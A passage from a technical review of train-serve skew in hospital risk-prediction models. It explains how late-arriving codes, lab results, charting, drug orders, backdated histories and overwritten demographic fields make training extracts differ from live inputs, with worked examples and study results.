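### Diagnoses that doctors already know

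A model can only use a diagnosis that is already in the live record in a form it can read. On day 1, the billing code is not there yet, even when the doctor knows the diagnosis. Ramadan and colleagues accept that doctors know many diagnoses by then. A broken leg is obvious on arrival, and most patients with diabetes have had it for years.

American hospitals mark whether each billed diagnosis was present on admission, but keeping only the codes with that mark can still let in diagnoses that were missing from the live record. Ramadan and colleagues point out that coders add the mark after they have assigned the code. A condition can also be present before anyone has diagnosed it. In the appendicitis example from the previous section, the patient had appendicitis on arrival, so the code would pass the filter, even though the live record contained only abdominal pain.

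Codes from earlier visits are a better source. *Leveraging Electronic Health Records to Learn Progression Path for Severe Maternal Morbidity* treats the order of codes within one visit as unreliable but the order between visits as usable. Michigan's infection model took its 983 diagnosis inputs only from visits in the previous 90 days. Ötles and colleagues found that these inputs contributed little to the model's skew, since replacing the live versions with the warehouse versions changed the AUROC by only 0.002.

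Codes from earlier stays can still cause skew. If a patient goes home on Friday and returns on Monday, the coder may not have started on the first stay. The live model then has no codes from that stay, but the extract will later contain all of them as history. The query for the patient's history must also exclude the current stay. Albu and colleagues note, for example, that if a history of bacteremia (bacteria in the blood) turns out to be the best predictor of bacteremia, the history may include the current admission.

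A problem list may also be usable if the hospital stores the time of each entry. MIMIC includes no problem-list codes, so researchers cannot use it to test how well problem lists work. Ramadan and colleagues add that codes reflect what clinicians think, which does not always match the patient's condition.

For some conditions, a laboratory result may be a better input than any code. *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes* (Guo, Morse and colleagues, 2023) compared codes with test results for seven conditions, including acute kidney injury and low blood sugar, at a children's hospital in Toronto and at Stanford's hospitals for children and adults. When test results showed a condition during an admission, the admission had a code for it only about 20% of the time on average. When they did not, the code was absent 98% of the time.

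Coding habits also varied between hospitals. The odds that an admission had a code for high potassium were 18 times as high at Stanford's children's hospital as at Toronto's, and the test results did not explain the difference. So although the diagnoses in an extract are more complete than those in the live record, they are still a poor guide to which conditions patients had.

### Patient class and who gets a score

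Patient class is an administrative code for the type of stay, such as inpatient or observation. American hospitals bill observation as outpatient care, even if the patient spends the night in an ordinary ward bed. Staff may change the class from observation to inpatient when an illness turns out to be serious, or from inpatient to observation after a review.

This can change which patients get a score. The stroke patient is an inpatient in the extract, so the training data may include day 1, but a live system that selected patients by their current class would have skipped that day. If a patient's class changed from inpatient to observation, the live system would have scored someone the extract leaves out.

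Michigan used class codes to select the admissions for its training data. Because the codes can change during a stay, the team switched to the hospital census for live scoring. The census tracks everyone currently in the hospital, so it reliably showed who had been there for at least three calendar days, the study's minimum.

The two rules may not select exactly the same people. Ötles and colleagues extracted the live year again from the warehouse for the patients the live system had scored, so their comparison of the two routes leaves out any effect of the new selection rule. That effect would be part of what they measured as temporal shift, because class codes determined which patients were included in the earlier year. The model also used class codes to identify earlier inpatient stays, so a change of class could alter a patient's history.

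Selecting patients by diagnosis can cause a larger mismatch. A developer might train a score for heart patients on everyone discharged with a heart-disease code, but no patient has a discharge code on day 1. Albu and colleagues recommend criteria available at the first prediction, such as the reason for admission or codes from earlier stays. Scoring could instead begin when the patient moves to the cardiology ward.

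### Ward locations

Codes for a patient's location can differ between the routes even if nobody revises them, as Michigan's inconsistent ward codes did. The infection model had 932 inputs for locations in the hospital. Suppose the program that prepares the training data turns bed 7A-12 into ward "7A", and the live program turns it into "7A-Surgery". If the model learned a weight only for "7A", in live use it will treat the patient as being on no known ward.

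An error like this can also affect other inputs. The Michigan model used colonization pressure, which measures a patient's exposure to the infection from others in the same unit or hospital and depends partly on knowing which unit each patient is in. Still, Michigan would have gained little by making the two routes agree, since using the warehouse's locations raised the AUROC by only 0.003.

### When the code system changes

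The code systems themselves also change. According to ForwardHealth, the US government updates the ICD-10 codes every October 1, and 3M revises the logic of APR DRG every year, partly to keep up with those updates. The meaning of an existing number can also change. MIMIC's *The drgcodes table* advises users to select payment groups by both number and description, because the same number has sometimes stood for completely different diagnoses.

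A coding change is temporal drift if it reaches both routes together. For example, a model trained on data from before 2020, when a code for COVID-19 came into use, has no weight for that code, so the code doesn't affect the score through either route. The model may become less accurate, but its inputs still match across the two routes. Skew arises when someone updates only one route. This is often the warehouse, because analysts want to use the same codes for all years.

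The switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 on October 1, 2015, for example, changed the code for type 2 diabetes without complications from 250.00 to E11.9. Suppose that a hospital's data warehouse team converts all old diagnoses to ICD-10, and a developer trains a model on the converted data. One of the model's inputs is whether the patient has had code E11.9 at any visit in the past year.

The model goes live in December 2015, and a patient with diabetes arrives whose last visit was in August. In the extract, the August visit has the converted code E11.9, so the input is "yes". The live feed reads the original record, where the visit still has 250.00, so the input is "no". If the model is a logistic regression, the effect on the score is easy to calculate. Let the weight for diabetes be 0.7, and let everything else in the patient's sum come to −3.0:

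extract: 1 / (1 + e^2.3) = 0.091

live: 1 / (1 + e^3.0) = 0.047

The patient's estimated risk is 9.1% with the extract's input but only 4.7% with the live one, so a live system with an alarm threshold of 8% would not flag the patient. The fault would disappear without a fix in October 2016, when all visits in the past year have ICD-10 codes. If the input covered the past five years, the fault would last until October 2020. If neither route converted the old codes, the input would be "no" on both, which would be wrong about the patient but would not be skew.

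Converting the codes on both routes prevents this fault only if both use the same rules, and the rules are not obvious. *Data Drift in Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes* (Grundmann, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the official conversion tables, about 24% of the ICD-9 codes have an identical counterpart in ICD-10, but only about 5% of the ICD-10 codes have one in ICD-9. Most others have an approximate match. Some have several possible matches, and choosing between them requires expert knowledge.

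Grundmann and colleagues converted everything to ICD-9, as did Ramadan and colleagues. This leaves fewer ambiguous cases but loses the finer distinctions of ICD-10. Even after conversion, there would be skew if the warehouse team and the live team chose different matches for the same code.

Grouping codes into broad chapters does not fully solve the problem either. In the MIMIC-IV data that Fernández-Narro and colleagues studied, circulatory diagnoses became less frequent after the switch to the new revision and codes for symptoms and abnormal findings became more frequent, while the overall death rate stayed about the same. The researchers think some codes had moved to other chapters in the new revision. This was drift, but a live program that grouped the codes differently than in training would add skew.

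Hospitals also rename items in their own software. Albu and colleagues give the example of a catheter that staff record as "CVC" in one period and "central venous catheter" in another. Drugs and laboratory tests can also be renamed. As with the laboratory's new assay code, renaming causes skew if only the warehouse team updates its list of names, and here the update also applies to past records. If the new name appears in March and an analyst adds it to the list in June, the next extract will include the catheters from March to June, although the live model ran without them.

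## Laboratory, vital-sign and medication entries that arrive late

Laboratory results, vital signs and drug entries mostly reach the record within minutes or hours, while a billing code can take weeks. A live score therefore has nearly all of these entries but lacks the newest, which are often the most important when a patient is getting worse.

### From the order to the abnormal flag

A laboratory test starts with a doctor's order, which includes the time it was placed and often a planned time for taking the sample. A nurse draws the blood and sends it to the laboratory, where staff log its arrival. An analyzer produces a preliminary result, which a technologist or specialist validates before the laboratory releases the final result. If someone later finds a mistake, such as a mislabeled tube, the laboratory issues a correction.

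According to Albu and colleagues, an extract typically keeps only two of these times, the collection of the sample and the final result.

| Step | What a live score could read | Time in a typical extract |
|---|---|---|
| Order | That a doctor wants the test | Missing |
| Collection | That a sample exists | Kept |
| Receipt by the laboratory | Nothing new about the patient | Missing |
| Preliminary result | A value that may still change | Missing |
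| Final result | The validated value | Kept |
| Correction | The new value, from then on | Often overwrites the final result's time |
| Abnormal flag | Whether the value is outside the normal range | Usually none of its own |

Sorting by collection time puts the result into the training data too early, as with the thyroid test. Sorting by the time of the final result is much safer, but it can put the result in too late. If the live feed passes on preliminary results, the live score may have received the value well before the final result was recorded. After a correction, the extract may also contain a value that no live score used.

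The flag that marks a lab result as abnormal can arrive even later than the final result, up to a day later at Michigan. The model that Ötles and colleagues studied runs once a day, so it could score a patient whose dangerously high potassium is in the record but not yet flagged. An input based on the lab value itself would avoid this problem.

A first result can lead to further testing. When Michigan's laboratory tests for *C. difficile*, for example, it looks for an antigen and a toxin, and runs a genetic test only if the two results disagree. A follow-up test can also change the name under which a result appears, in which case a live query for the final name will find nothing until the change is made.

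The wait for routine blood tests is usually short. In *MILM*, Chung, Li and colleagues (2026) used MIMIC-IV to measure the time between collection and storage for tests from patients' first 24 hours in intensive care.

| Item | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Glucose | 3 minutes |
| Hemoglobin | 4 minutes |
| White blood cell count | 32 minutes |
| Creatinine | 65 minutes |
| Vancomycin level | 95 minutes |
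| Radiology report | 3.2 hours |

The figures for glucose and hemoglobin are presumably so low because staff often measure both with bedside devices. For emergency patients at the same hospital, *EarlyDx* reports a median delay of 1.2 hours for laboratory results and 1.8 hours for radiology reports. Both studies found much shorter delays than the 4 to 12 hours that MIMIC's documentation gives as usual for laboratory results. Some results take much longer than the median. The mean delay for radiology reports in intensive care was 5.7 hours, and Albu and colleagues point out that a positive microbiology result often arrives more than a day after the blood draw, because bacteria take time to grow.

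### A lactate result that misses the score

An hour's delay in a laboratory result can change whether a risk score triggers an alarm. Suppose a logistic regression model scores a patient at 08:00. A nurse drew the patient's blood at 07:40, and at 08:35 the laboratory reports a high lactate, a sign that the patient's tissues may be short of oxygen. Without the lactate result, the patient's weights add up to −2.0, and a high lactate adds 1.5.

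training row: 1 / (1 + e^0.5) = 0.38

live row: 1 / (1 + e^2.0) = 0.12

The training row includes the lactate because the blood draw came before 08:00. With an alarm threshold of 0.20, the model would flag this patient in a test on the extract but not on the ward. If the patient then deteriorates, the test will count a correct early warning that no doctor would have received. A risk of 0.20 corresponds to a sum of −1.39, so any other missing result with a weight above 0.61 would have made the same difference to this patient.

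The harm from the delay depends on when the score runs next. If it runs every hour, the alarm comes at 09:00. If it runs once a day, the alarm comes the next morning, when the lactate is more than 24 hours old.

The number of missing results also depends on the time of day the score is run. If the ward draws everybody's blood at around 07:40, a run at 08:00 will miss nearly every patient's new results, while a run at 09:30 would catch most of them. An average over all hours would understate this problem. Chung and colleagues found that only 3.3% of laboratory values, or 2.7 per patient, were still pending 24 hours after admission to intensive care, but patients are admitted at all hours, so not all of those 24-hour marks fall just after a blood round. Even so, in some stays 10% to 30% of all laboratory values and notes were pending, mostly from the end of the period.

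A hospital can also calculate the score whenever a new result arrives. The score then includes that result, but the training data need to follow the same schedule. If the developer creates a training row for each blood draw, this patient's row will describe a prediction made at 07:40 with the lactate already known. The live system could not make that prediction before 08:35.

### When "missing" can mean "pending"

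Brajer, Cozzi and colleagues (2020), in *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model*, labelled every missing value "NA" so that Duke's model for predicting death in hospital could learn from missing values as well as recorded ones.

Such a model will underestimate the risk of a patient whose result is only pending, and averages can hide the error. Suppose that in a training extract of 10,000 patients, 1,000 have a lactate result and 20% of those fall seriously ill. Of the 9,000 without a result, only 2% do, so the model learns to predict a 2% risk when the result is missing. In live use, 400 of the 1,000 results are still pending when the score runs, so 9,400 patients have no result. If the patients with pending results also fall seriously ill at a rate of 20%, 260 of the 9,400 will do so, or 2.8%. That average is only 0.8 percentage points above the model's prediction,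 but for the 400 patients with pending results, the model predicts a 2% risk when the actual risk is 20%.

Sankaranarayanan, Balan and colleagues (2021), in *COVID-19 Mortality Prediction From Deep Learning*, measured how much the pattern of recorded and missing values adds to a model's performance. They used records from Mayo Clinic hospitals to predict whether patients would die within 21 days of their first positive COVID-19 test. Their best model was a neural network that receives each measurement along with markers for what is missing and how long ago the last value was recorded. Its AUROC in cross-validation was 0.938. This fell to 0.904 when the researchers replaced every laboratory value with a coin flip but left the pattern of tests intact, and to 0.890 when they removed the laboratory tests entirely. Knowing which tests doctors had ordered, and when, therefore added 0.014 even without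 the results. This is a rough figure, since the standard errors were about 0.006, but removing any single variable lowered the AUROC by less.

The Mayo team arranged all results by collection time, because this most accurately represents the patient's biology. It acknowledged that this causes a problem in a live system when a result is late. The hospital can wait for the result, which keeps the inputs consistent with the training data but delays the prediction, or it can run the model on time and treat the result as missing, which biases the prediction. The team thought some results could take 48 hours during a pandemic.

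The team answered that the model still reached an AUROC of 0.916 with data from only the first 12 hours after the positive test, instead of 72. This is good evidence that early prediction is possible, but it doesn't test the effect of late results. In the 12-hour data, every sample already has its result, and a gap still means that nobody took a sample. In a live system at hour 12, the results of slow tests would be missing, and those gaps would give the model false information about the doctors' thinking. The team also tested the model on 2,372 later patients, but again arranged their results by collection time.

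The same study's handling of vital signs could cause skew even if no entry arrived late. For each calendar day, the researchers took the highest and lowest readings and attached them to every laboratory time point of that day. A row for a blood test at 06:00 could therefore include a fever from 22:00. This does little harm for days before the prediction, because a live system would also have the whole day's readings, but on the day of the prediction it would have only the readings so far.

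Chung and colleagues tested pending results more directly. They trained a language model on complete data to predict death in hospital from a patient's laboratory results and clinical notes, formatted as a list of times, names and values. They then hid every value that the hospital had not yet stored at hour 24. In one version they left out the pending items, and in another they listed them without a value, so that the input still showed that someone had taken a sample.

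| Pending items at hour 24 | AUROC, death in hospital | AUROC, length of stay |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, as in an ordinary test | 0.813 | 0.788 |
| Left out | 0.795 | 0.776 |
| Listed without a value | 0.803 | 0.771 |

Listing the pending items recovered about half of the loss for predictions of death but made predictions of length of stay slightly worse. The training data contained no such mixture of complete and incomplete entries, which may be why the extra information did not always help.

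These losses overstate the effect of late laboratory results, because the test also hid clinical notes, about 14% of which were pending. The study's five comparison models used only laboratory results, so they show that effect more clearly. In predicting death in hospital, four lost 0.005 to 0.008 of AUROC and the fifth gained 0.015. In predicting length of stay, only one did worse. Most of these changes are no larger than the variation between training runs. Late laboratory results therefore seem to have little effect on average performance for patients in intensive care with fast routine tests. However, the test used the laboratory's storage time, and a live feed with its own delay would miss more results. The average also reveals little about the few patients, like the one with the high lactate, whose newest result decides whether there is an alarm.

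### Late charting of vital signs

Laboratory computers file results as soon as they are ready, but many vital signs don't enter the record until a nurse types them in. Lurie Children's, a hospital in Chicago, distinguishes back charting, in which a nurse measures vital signs and documents them later, from batch charting, in which a nurse enters a group of them for a past period. It found that these delays affect the decision support in its Epic software. Bedside monitors can add to the delays because nurses can retrieve the readings remotely and so have less reason to chart them right away.

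*Effect of a Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring System* measured the delay in recording vital signs on general wards. Vital signs reached the record a mean of 44.7 minutes (SD 14.4) after measurement with ordinary charting and 4.3 minutes (SD 2.9) with wireless monitors. The study also timed calls to the rapid response team, which treats patients who deteriorate on a ward. With ordinary charting, the call came a mean of 41.8 minutes after the measurement, about three minutes before the average entry. A risk score that relied on those entries would often have been too late to prompt the call.

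Emergencies can delay charting for much longer. *Evaluation of comprehensiveness and reliability of electronic health records concerning resuscitation efforts* examined records of resuscitation in academic intensive care units. In the 138 cases with enough information, the median delay before staff documented the event was 125.5 minutes, with an interquartile range of 188.3 minutes. The delay was 17 minutes or less in a tenth of the cases and more than six hours in another tenth. This suggests that the record is furthest behind when the patient is sickest, as one would expect if nurses are busy treating the patient. The recorded times are also uncertain. In half of the cases, the record's shortest and longest figures for the duration of the resuscitation differed by at least 5 minutes.

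An extract may not show these delays. In an example from Albu and colleagues, a nurse completes a task at 09:12 and enters it at 11:31, after finishing the round, but the software fills in the planned time of 08:00. The training row for a 09:00 score would then include an observation that nobody had made yet. If a large share of the times in a column are exact hours, the column probably does not show when staff entered the data. It may not even show that they did the task, because in some systems an exact hour can belong to a task that was planned but never carried out.

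*When Copying Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of forecasting clinical assessments, reports an extreme case in which all 585,791 entries from the assessment forms had a time of 14:00. This was the reference time of the 24-hour period that each form described, and the export contained no entry time. Nobody could therefore measure the delay from these data or correct for it with a filter.

Nurses sometimes enter things early as well. In interviews for *Manifestations and Potential Consequences of Information Distortion in Electronic Nursing Records*, one nurse described colleagues who copy assessment forms and care plans in advance, then do their rounds, which can take an hour, and make changes without correcting the time. A live score run during the round would use the copied assessment, but the extract would later contain the corrected one under the same time. Another nurse described marking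 a blood transfusion as finished on schedule while it was still running.

### Drug orders and drug doses

In a hospital, a doctor orders a drug, a pharmacist checks the order and dispenses the drug, and a nurse gives it to the patient and charts the dose. An extract may store these steps in different tables, and the choice of table affects how early a score can reflect the drug and how much the score's inputs change afterwards.

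Suppose that a doctor suspects a serious infection and orders the antibiotic vancomycin for seven days. A model has the input "on vancomycin", and the live record develops as follows:

| Time | What happened | Input from orders | Input from doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Doctor orders the drug | Yes | No |
| 10:30 | Pharmacy dispenses it | Yes | No |
| 11:00 | Nurse gives the first dose | Yes | No |
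| 11:40 | Nurse charts the dose | Yes | Yes |

The order is available 2 hours and 40 minutes earlier, but orders are more likely to change. If the doctor cancels this one at 09:40, a live score calculated at 09:15 will have used "yes", while an extract that omits cancelled orders will give "no" for 09:15.

Start and end dates change too. Suppose instead that the treatment goes ahead, but the doctor stops it on day 2 because the tests show no infection, and the software changes the order's end date. The live record on day 1 shows a planned course of seven days, but the extract shows a course of two. A model that uses course length as an input would have skew, and possibly label leakage, because a short course is some evidence that the patient had no infection.

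Albu and colleagues note that pharmacy orders in some extracts may have a date but no time. If the developer's software reads a bare date as midnight, an order placed at 15:00 will appear in that morning's training row.

Michigan replaced medication orders with administrations, the doses that nurses chart. Ötles and colleagues explain that order times are available earlier, but doctors frequently cancel or update orders, whereas administration records are more stable. The change delays the data, perhaps by a few hours, which was probably acceptable for a daily infection score. For a sepsis score that runs every 15 minutes, the same delay could use up most of the available warning time.

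Using doses does not remove skew entirely, because the record of a dose usually has at least two times. *Data Challenges With Real-Time Safety Event Detection And Clinical Decision Support* describes one for when the action happened and one for when it was documented. In the vancomycin example, an extract sorted by action time would show the dose from 11:00, but the live score could not use it until 11:40. The same article discusses software that compares orders with doses to catch medication errors. Waiting a long time for late charting delays the detection of errors, but waiting only briefly causes false alarms about doses that a nurse has given but not yet charted.

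Michigan's results suggest that medication data caused more trouble there than laboratory results or vital signs. In the first half of the live year, replacing the live inputs for current medications with the warehouse versions raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.774. Doing the same for laboratory results or vital signs did not raise it. One likely reason is that laboratory results reached the live and warehouse routes through the same interface. The model also had 2,731 inputs for current medications and only 17 for vital signs, so late vital signs had little chance of affecting the score. A model built mainly on heart rate and blood pressure could give a very different result.

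### Delay from the scoring schedule

Even if staff entered everything immediately, a score could still be out of date because the hospital copies the data and runs the model only at set times. At Duke, the reporting database updates at midnight, the upload takes about four hours, and the mortality model runs at 5:00. A patient admitted at 23:59 gets a score 5 hours later, but one admitted two minutes after that misses the update and waits 29 hours. The median stay in Duke's live test was 3.5 days, so the longest wait would take up about a third of a typical stay.

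This delay is not in itself train-serve skew, because Duke's model uses only data from before the admission order, both in training and in live use. Waiting may even reduce skew, because results that were pending at admission have time to arrive. Pending results for the patient admitted at 00:01 have almost a day to reach the next midnight update, while a 23:30 blood test for the patient admitted at 23:59 might miss that night's update. The inputs could therefore be less complete for patients admitted late in the evening, even with the same code and equally fast charting.

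Duke's clinicians wanted to have more goals-of-care conversations soon after admission, and a score from the next morning can still help with that. Because of the delay, the score would be of little use for a patient who deteriorates during the first night.

Delayed data extracts cause skew when developers build the training data without the same delay. *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (2023) describes models that use a midnight extract, which becomes available at 8:00. Physicians pointed out that relevant information may arrive in those eight hours. If a developer built training rows for 8:00 from everything known at 8:00, each row would contain eight hours of data that the live model lacks. Rows built from the record at midnight would match the live inputs, but the data behind each score would still be eight hours old when doctors first see it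 and 32 hours old just before the next score arrives. The hospital network was working on running its models inside the record system to get fresher data.

Wingert, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective validation and real-time implementation*, describe a model used at UCLA to predict death in hospital after surgery. The list of patients booked for surgery updates every 15 minutes because it needs little processing. Clinical inputs, such as laboratory results, update every six hours because the software has to combine and check data from several tables. If the clinical update runs at noon, a patient booked at 13:00 for urgent surgery could be on the list by 13:15, but a lactate result from 12:30 would not reach the model until 18:00, when the operation might be over.

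Most patients had more time than that, with an average of 16.4 hours between the transfer of their data and the start of surgery. The software sent a score to the record only when the score had changed, so a long gap does not necessarily mean the inputs were out of date. The six-hour schedule mainly affects patients who need surgery at short notice, whose condition is also more likely to change within six hours.

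## Histories and demographic fields completed after the fact

Most risk scores also use facts from before the current stay, such as earlier admissions, long-standing conditions and the patient's home address. Staff and software keep adding to and correcting these records, often dating the changes earlier than they were made, though a developer may assume that the records no longer change by the time the score runs.

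### A patient who returns within the week

Suppose a hospital patient starts an antibiotic on Saturday, goes home on Monday and is readmitted that Thursday. At noon on Thursday, an infection score runs. One of its inputs is whether the patient has had this antibiotic in the past 90 days. The patient's history comes from a research warehouse that, like Michigan's, receives each entry between one day and one week after staff make it.

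| Warehouse delay | Newest entries the score can read | Days of the antibiotic in the live history |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Wednesday, after the discharge | 3 of 3 |
| 4 days | Sunday | 2 of 3 |
| 7 days | The first Thursday | None |

The training extract always contains all three days, so with a seven-day delay the input is "yes" in training and "no" in live use. At Michigan, admissions and discharges reach the warehouse through a separate, faster interface, so a live history could contain a five-day stay with almost no drugs recorded.

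This fault only affects patients who return before the warehouse is updated. If the same patient returned a month later, the two inputs would match. An average over all patients could therefore make the problem look minor, even though recent antibiotics matter for precisely these patients, such as someone discharged three days earlier.

When the most recent days are filled in from near-real-time tables, as at Michigan, a day may be missing from both sources if the warehouse job runs late, and the same dose may appear in both if it runs early. A duplicate doesn't change a yes-or-no input but would distort a count. Even with the added days, medication history had the largest measured effect on accuracy of any group of inputs at Michigan. The lengths of earlier stays had a much smaller effect. When Ötles and colleagues replaced the live values with the warehouse values, the AUROC rose by only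 0.001.

### Outside records and backdated diagnoses

Part of a patient's history may be in another hospital's records. Suppose a patient arrives on Monday, and on Tuesday a doctor requests those records, finds a diagnosis of heart failure from 2019, and adds it to the problem list with 2019 as the year of onset. An extract sorted by onset will show the diagnosis on Monday and at every other visit since 2019, including visits when nobody at this hospital knew about it.

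*Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* (Kim, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) describes a live model at Stanford that predicts whether a genetic test for blood cancers will find a harmful mutation. The team trained it on 3,472 past test orders from the research warehouse and then ran it on live data through the DEPLOYR system. The model lacked outside records, which sometimes contained earlier mutation results or a known blood disease. Many of the doctors in the study used these records, and this explained some of the strong disagreements between the model and the doctors.

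If the training data also lacked these records, the information was missing from both datasets and there was no skew. Skew would arise if the hospital added outside records to only the training data or only the live data. Despite careful mapping, the live inputs differed in distribution from the training inputs, and a software update changed the names of some drugs during the study. The AUROC was still 0.77 live, compared with 0.76 on past orders. But the study aimed for only about 100 live cases, and the interval of 0.66 to 0.87 is wide enough that performance could have fallen considerably.

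Doctors may also date a diagnosis to the start of the condition instead of the day they record it. *Immortal time bias for life-long conditions in retrospective observational studies* (Tyrer, Bhaskaran and Rutherford, 2022) used the general practice records of 33,867 people in England with an intellectual disability. Because the condition is lifelong, a doctor may date it to the patient's birth. Patients with a diagnosis dated to their year of birth accounted for 14.5% to 17.0% of follow-up time, depending on the period. The researchers could not tell whether a doctor had entered such a diagnosis when the patient joined the practice or years later.

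Applying a diagnosis to earlier years can also make a condition look less dangerous than it is. If a researcher treats a patient diagnosed in 2006 as diagnosed from 2000 onward, the data gain six years in which the patient could not have died, because the patient had to be alive in 2006 to receive the diagnosis. In the study's first period, 2000 to 2004, 38.5% of the follow-up time came before the first diagnosis. With that time included, 10-year-olds with an intellectual disability could expect to live another 65.6 years, compared with 58 to 60 years in the later periods. The difference shrank when the researchers excluded that time. A model trained to predict death from such data could learn that the diagnosis protects patients, and in live use it would score patients who have not yet been diagnosed.

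The database also has a "system date" for each diagnosis, which looks like an entry time but changes when the patient moves to another practice, the practice updates its software or somebody amends the record. When Tyrer and colleagues used it as the entry time, they lost 78.4% of the follow-up time in the first period and concluded that the date was unreliable. Developers should check what makes such a date change before relying on it.

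Some diagnoses never reach the structured record. *Temporal relationship of computed and structured diagnoses in electronic health record data* used blood pressure readings and laboratory results from one health system to identify patients who met the criteria for three common conditions. No matching diagnosis ever appeared for 39.8% of those with high blood pressure, 21.6% of those with high cholesterol and 5.2% of those with diabetes. These gaps are ordinary missing data rather than train-serve skew.

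### Deaths added from registries

A hospital usually knows when a patient dies on its wards but may not hear about a death at home. According to *Data Quality Assessment and Multi-Organizational Reporting*, most organizations in one American research network depend on federal, state or national death files for these deaths. Without them, a record can stay wrong for a long time. In *Patient characteristics and health system encounters of decedents not marked deceased*, a study of seriously ill primary care patients, 19% of those who had died were still not marked as dead in the record an average of a year and a half later.

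A late death record can look like skew, but it usually isn't skew as defined here, because death is usually the outcome a model predicts and not one of its inputs. Suppose a model flags 100 patients as likely to die within 90 days, and 30 of them do, 10 of them at home. If the hospital only learns of those 10 from a registry a year later, the positive predictive value will be 20% in an early check of the live model and 30% in a later extract, even though the model and its inputs are the same in both. Late death records can also affect which patients get a score, because a live outpatient model may score people who have already died, whom a later extract would leave out.

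Adding a registry can introduce errors as well as correct them. *Concordance of Death Information Between Two Health Systems Serving the Same Region* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) compared the records of two health systems with the US Social Security Administration's death file. Among 904,581 patients known to both systems, at least one of the three sources listed 19,691 as dead, but all three agreed on only 209. The federal file alone accounted for 20% of the deaths. Yet 8.5% of the patients listed as dead in that file had a hospital visit more than a year after their recorded death, so some of the dates or matches must be wrong.

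### Surgery forms in London

Hospitals also collect patients' histories on forms, which staff may complete after a score has run. Hunter, Vaidya and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a machine learning model*, measured how much this matters at University College London Hospitals, a group of public hospitals that uses Epic. They wanted to forecast how many intensive care beds patients would need after planned surgery.

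In the hospitals' existing system, an anesthetist assesses selected patients before surgery and records whether each should go to intensive care or an ordinary ward afterwards. But the record contained a planned destination before the day of surgery in only 51% of cases. The system treats a blank as a decision that the patient does not need intensive care.

The team used 38,656 operations from May 2019 to December 2023 at three sites. It trained and tuned its models on the earliest 85% and tested them on the latest 15%. The simpler model had 31 inputs, such as the planned length of the operation, the surgical specialty, laboratory results and vital signs. The fuller model had 38, which also included the destination on the booking form and the answers about medical conditions from the preassessment. Each model estimated every patient's chance of needing intensive care, and the team combined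 these chances into a daily forecast for each site. For example, three patients with chances of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 would need 1.5 beds on average.

The team then ran a silent trial for three weeks in April and May 2024, with new data every day and forecasts up to three days ahead. The trial covered 710 operations, and 81 patients went to intensive care after surgery.

The preassessment and booking data were 85–95% complete in the extract but only 45–55% complete in the live data. An exception in the extract was the planned destination on the booking form, which was unknown for a third of past operations. Laboratory results and details of the surgery were 90–95% complete in both.

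The table gives the root mean square error for the three sites one day before surgery. This is the square root of the average squared error in the number of beds, so lower is better. Errors of 0, 1 and 2 beds on three days would give 1.29.

| | Data | Simpler model | Fuller model | Existing bookings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Extract | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| AUROC | Live | 0.88 | 0.88 | – |
| Error, site A | Extract | 1.10 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
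| Error, site A | Live | 1.28 | 1.37 | 1.64 |
| Error, site B | Extract | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.92 |
| Error, site B | Live | 1.46 | 1.62 | 0.97 |
| Error, site C | Extract | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Error, site C | Live | 0.76 | 0.96 | 1.16 |

In the extract, the fuller model had a smaller error than the simpler one at sites A and C, and the same error at site B. In live use, it did worse at all three. As Hunter and colleagues point out, a team with only the extract would have preferred the fuller model. It might also have abandoned the project, because the existing bookings had the smallest error at every site.

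The bookings probably looked so good in the extract because it included plans that staff had entered at the last minute. They identified 80% of the patients who went to intensive care in the extract, but only 61% in the live data from one day before surgery. Of the past patients whose preassessment form gave intensive care as the destination, 81% went there, compared with 7% of those with no destination on the form. In the live data, however, a blank could also mean that the anesthetist had not yet completed the form.

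At site B, the bookings were almost as accurate live as in the extract, and more accurate than both models. Staff there may record their plans earlier. If so, skew can vary even between sites that share the same software and form. Sites A and C handled 72% of the operations.

The trial produced at most 22 daily forecasts per site, too few for the team to calculate confidence intervals for the forecast errors. For individual patients, the two models' live AUROCs were equal to two decimal places, with nearly identical confidence intervals (0.84–0.92 and 0.84–0.91). The evidence that the simpler model was better in live use therefore comes mainly from the bed forecasts.

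The patients had also changed, with intensive care following 16.5% of operations in the test set but only 11.4% in the live trial. This makes the slight improvement in the simpler model's Brier score, from 0.10 to 0.09, misleading. Giving every patient the average risk would have scored 0.138 in the test set and 0.101 in the live trial. The model therefore beat that baseline by more than a quarter on past operations but by only about a tenth in live use, although rounding makes both figures rough.

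Hunter and colleagues attribute the poorer live results to incomplete data rather than temporal drift, because both models had performed steadily over the eight months of the test set. That argument is not conclusive, since those months ended in December 2023 and the share of patients going to intensive care was almost a third lower in the trial. The live patients were also different people from those in the extract, so the comparison cannot separate skew from drift as Michigan's did. But both models scored the same 710 operations, and the fuller model's bed forecasts worsened more than the simpler model's at every site. A change in patients alone would not easily explain that difference, and the fuller model's extra inputs came from the forms that were half empty.

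### Databases that keep one value per person

Many databases store demographic details once per patient instead of once per visit, so a new value replaces the old one throughout the patient's history, even if every form was filled in on time.

The OMOP format has a table with one row per person. UCLH's *Person*, the London hospitals' guide to this table, notes that details such as location are "assumed to be constant" though they may change during a person's life. The address is the last known one, as it is in HL7's *Definitions for the Person logical model*. OHDSI's *Table name*, from the community that maintains OMOP, gives the rules for converting an American insurance dataset to OMOP. The source has a record for every month of a person's membership, but the conversion takes demographic details from only the most recent record.

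Suppose a hospital patient visits in 2019 and again in 2024, and a developer attaches the latest values to both visits:

| Field | Live record in 2019 | 2019 visit in the extract |
|---|---|---|
| County | A | B |
| Marital status | Married | Widowed |
| Insurance | None | Medicaid |
| Body mass index | 27 | 19 |

A patient might weigh 78 kilograms in 2019, fall to 55 kilograms because of cancer, and die in 2024. If the patient's 2019 training record contains a body mass index calculated from the later weight, a model that predicts death within five years would learn from a sign of the final illness that was not present in 2019. This is label leakage as well as skew. A developer can avoid it by using the last weight measured before the prediction, since hospitals normally keep dated weights, but earlier addresses and marital statuses may no longer exist.

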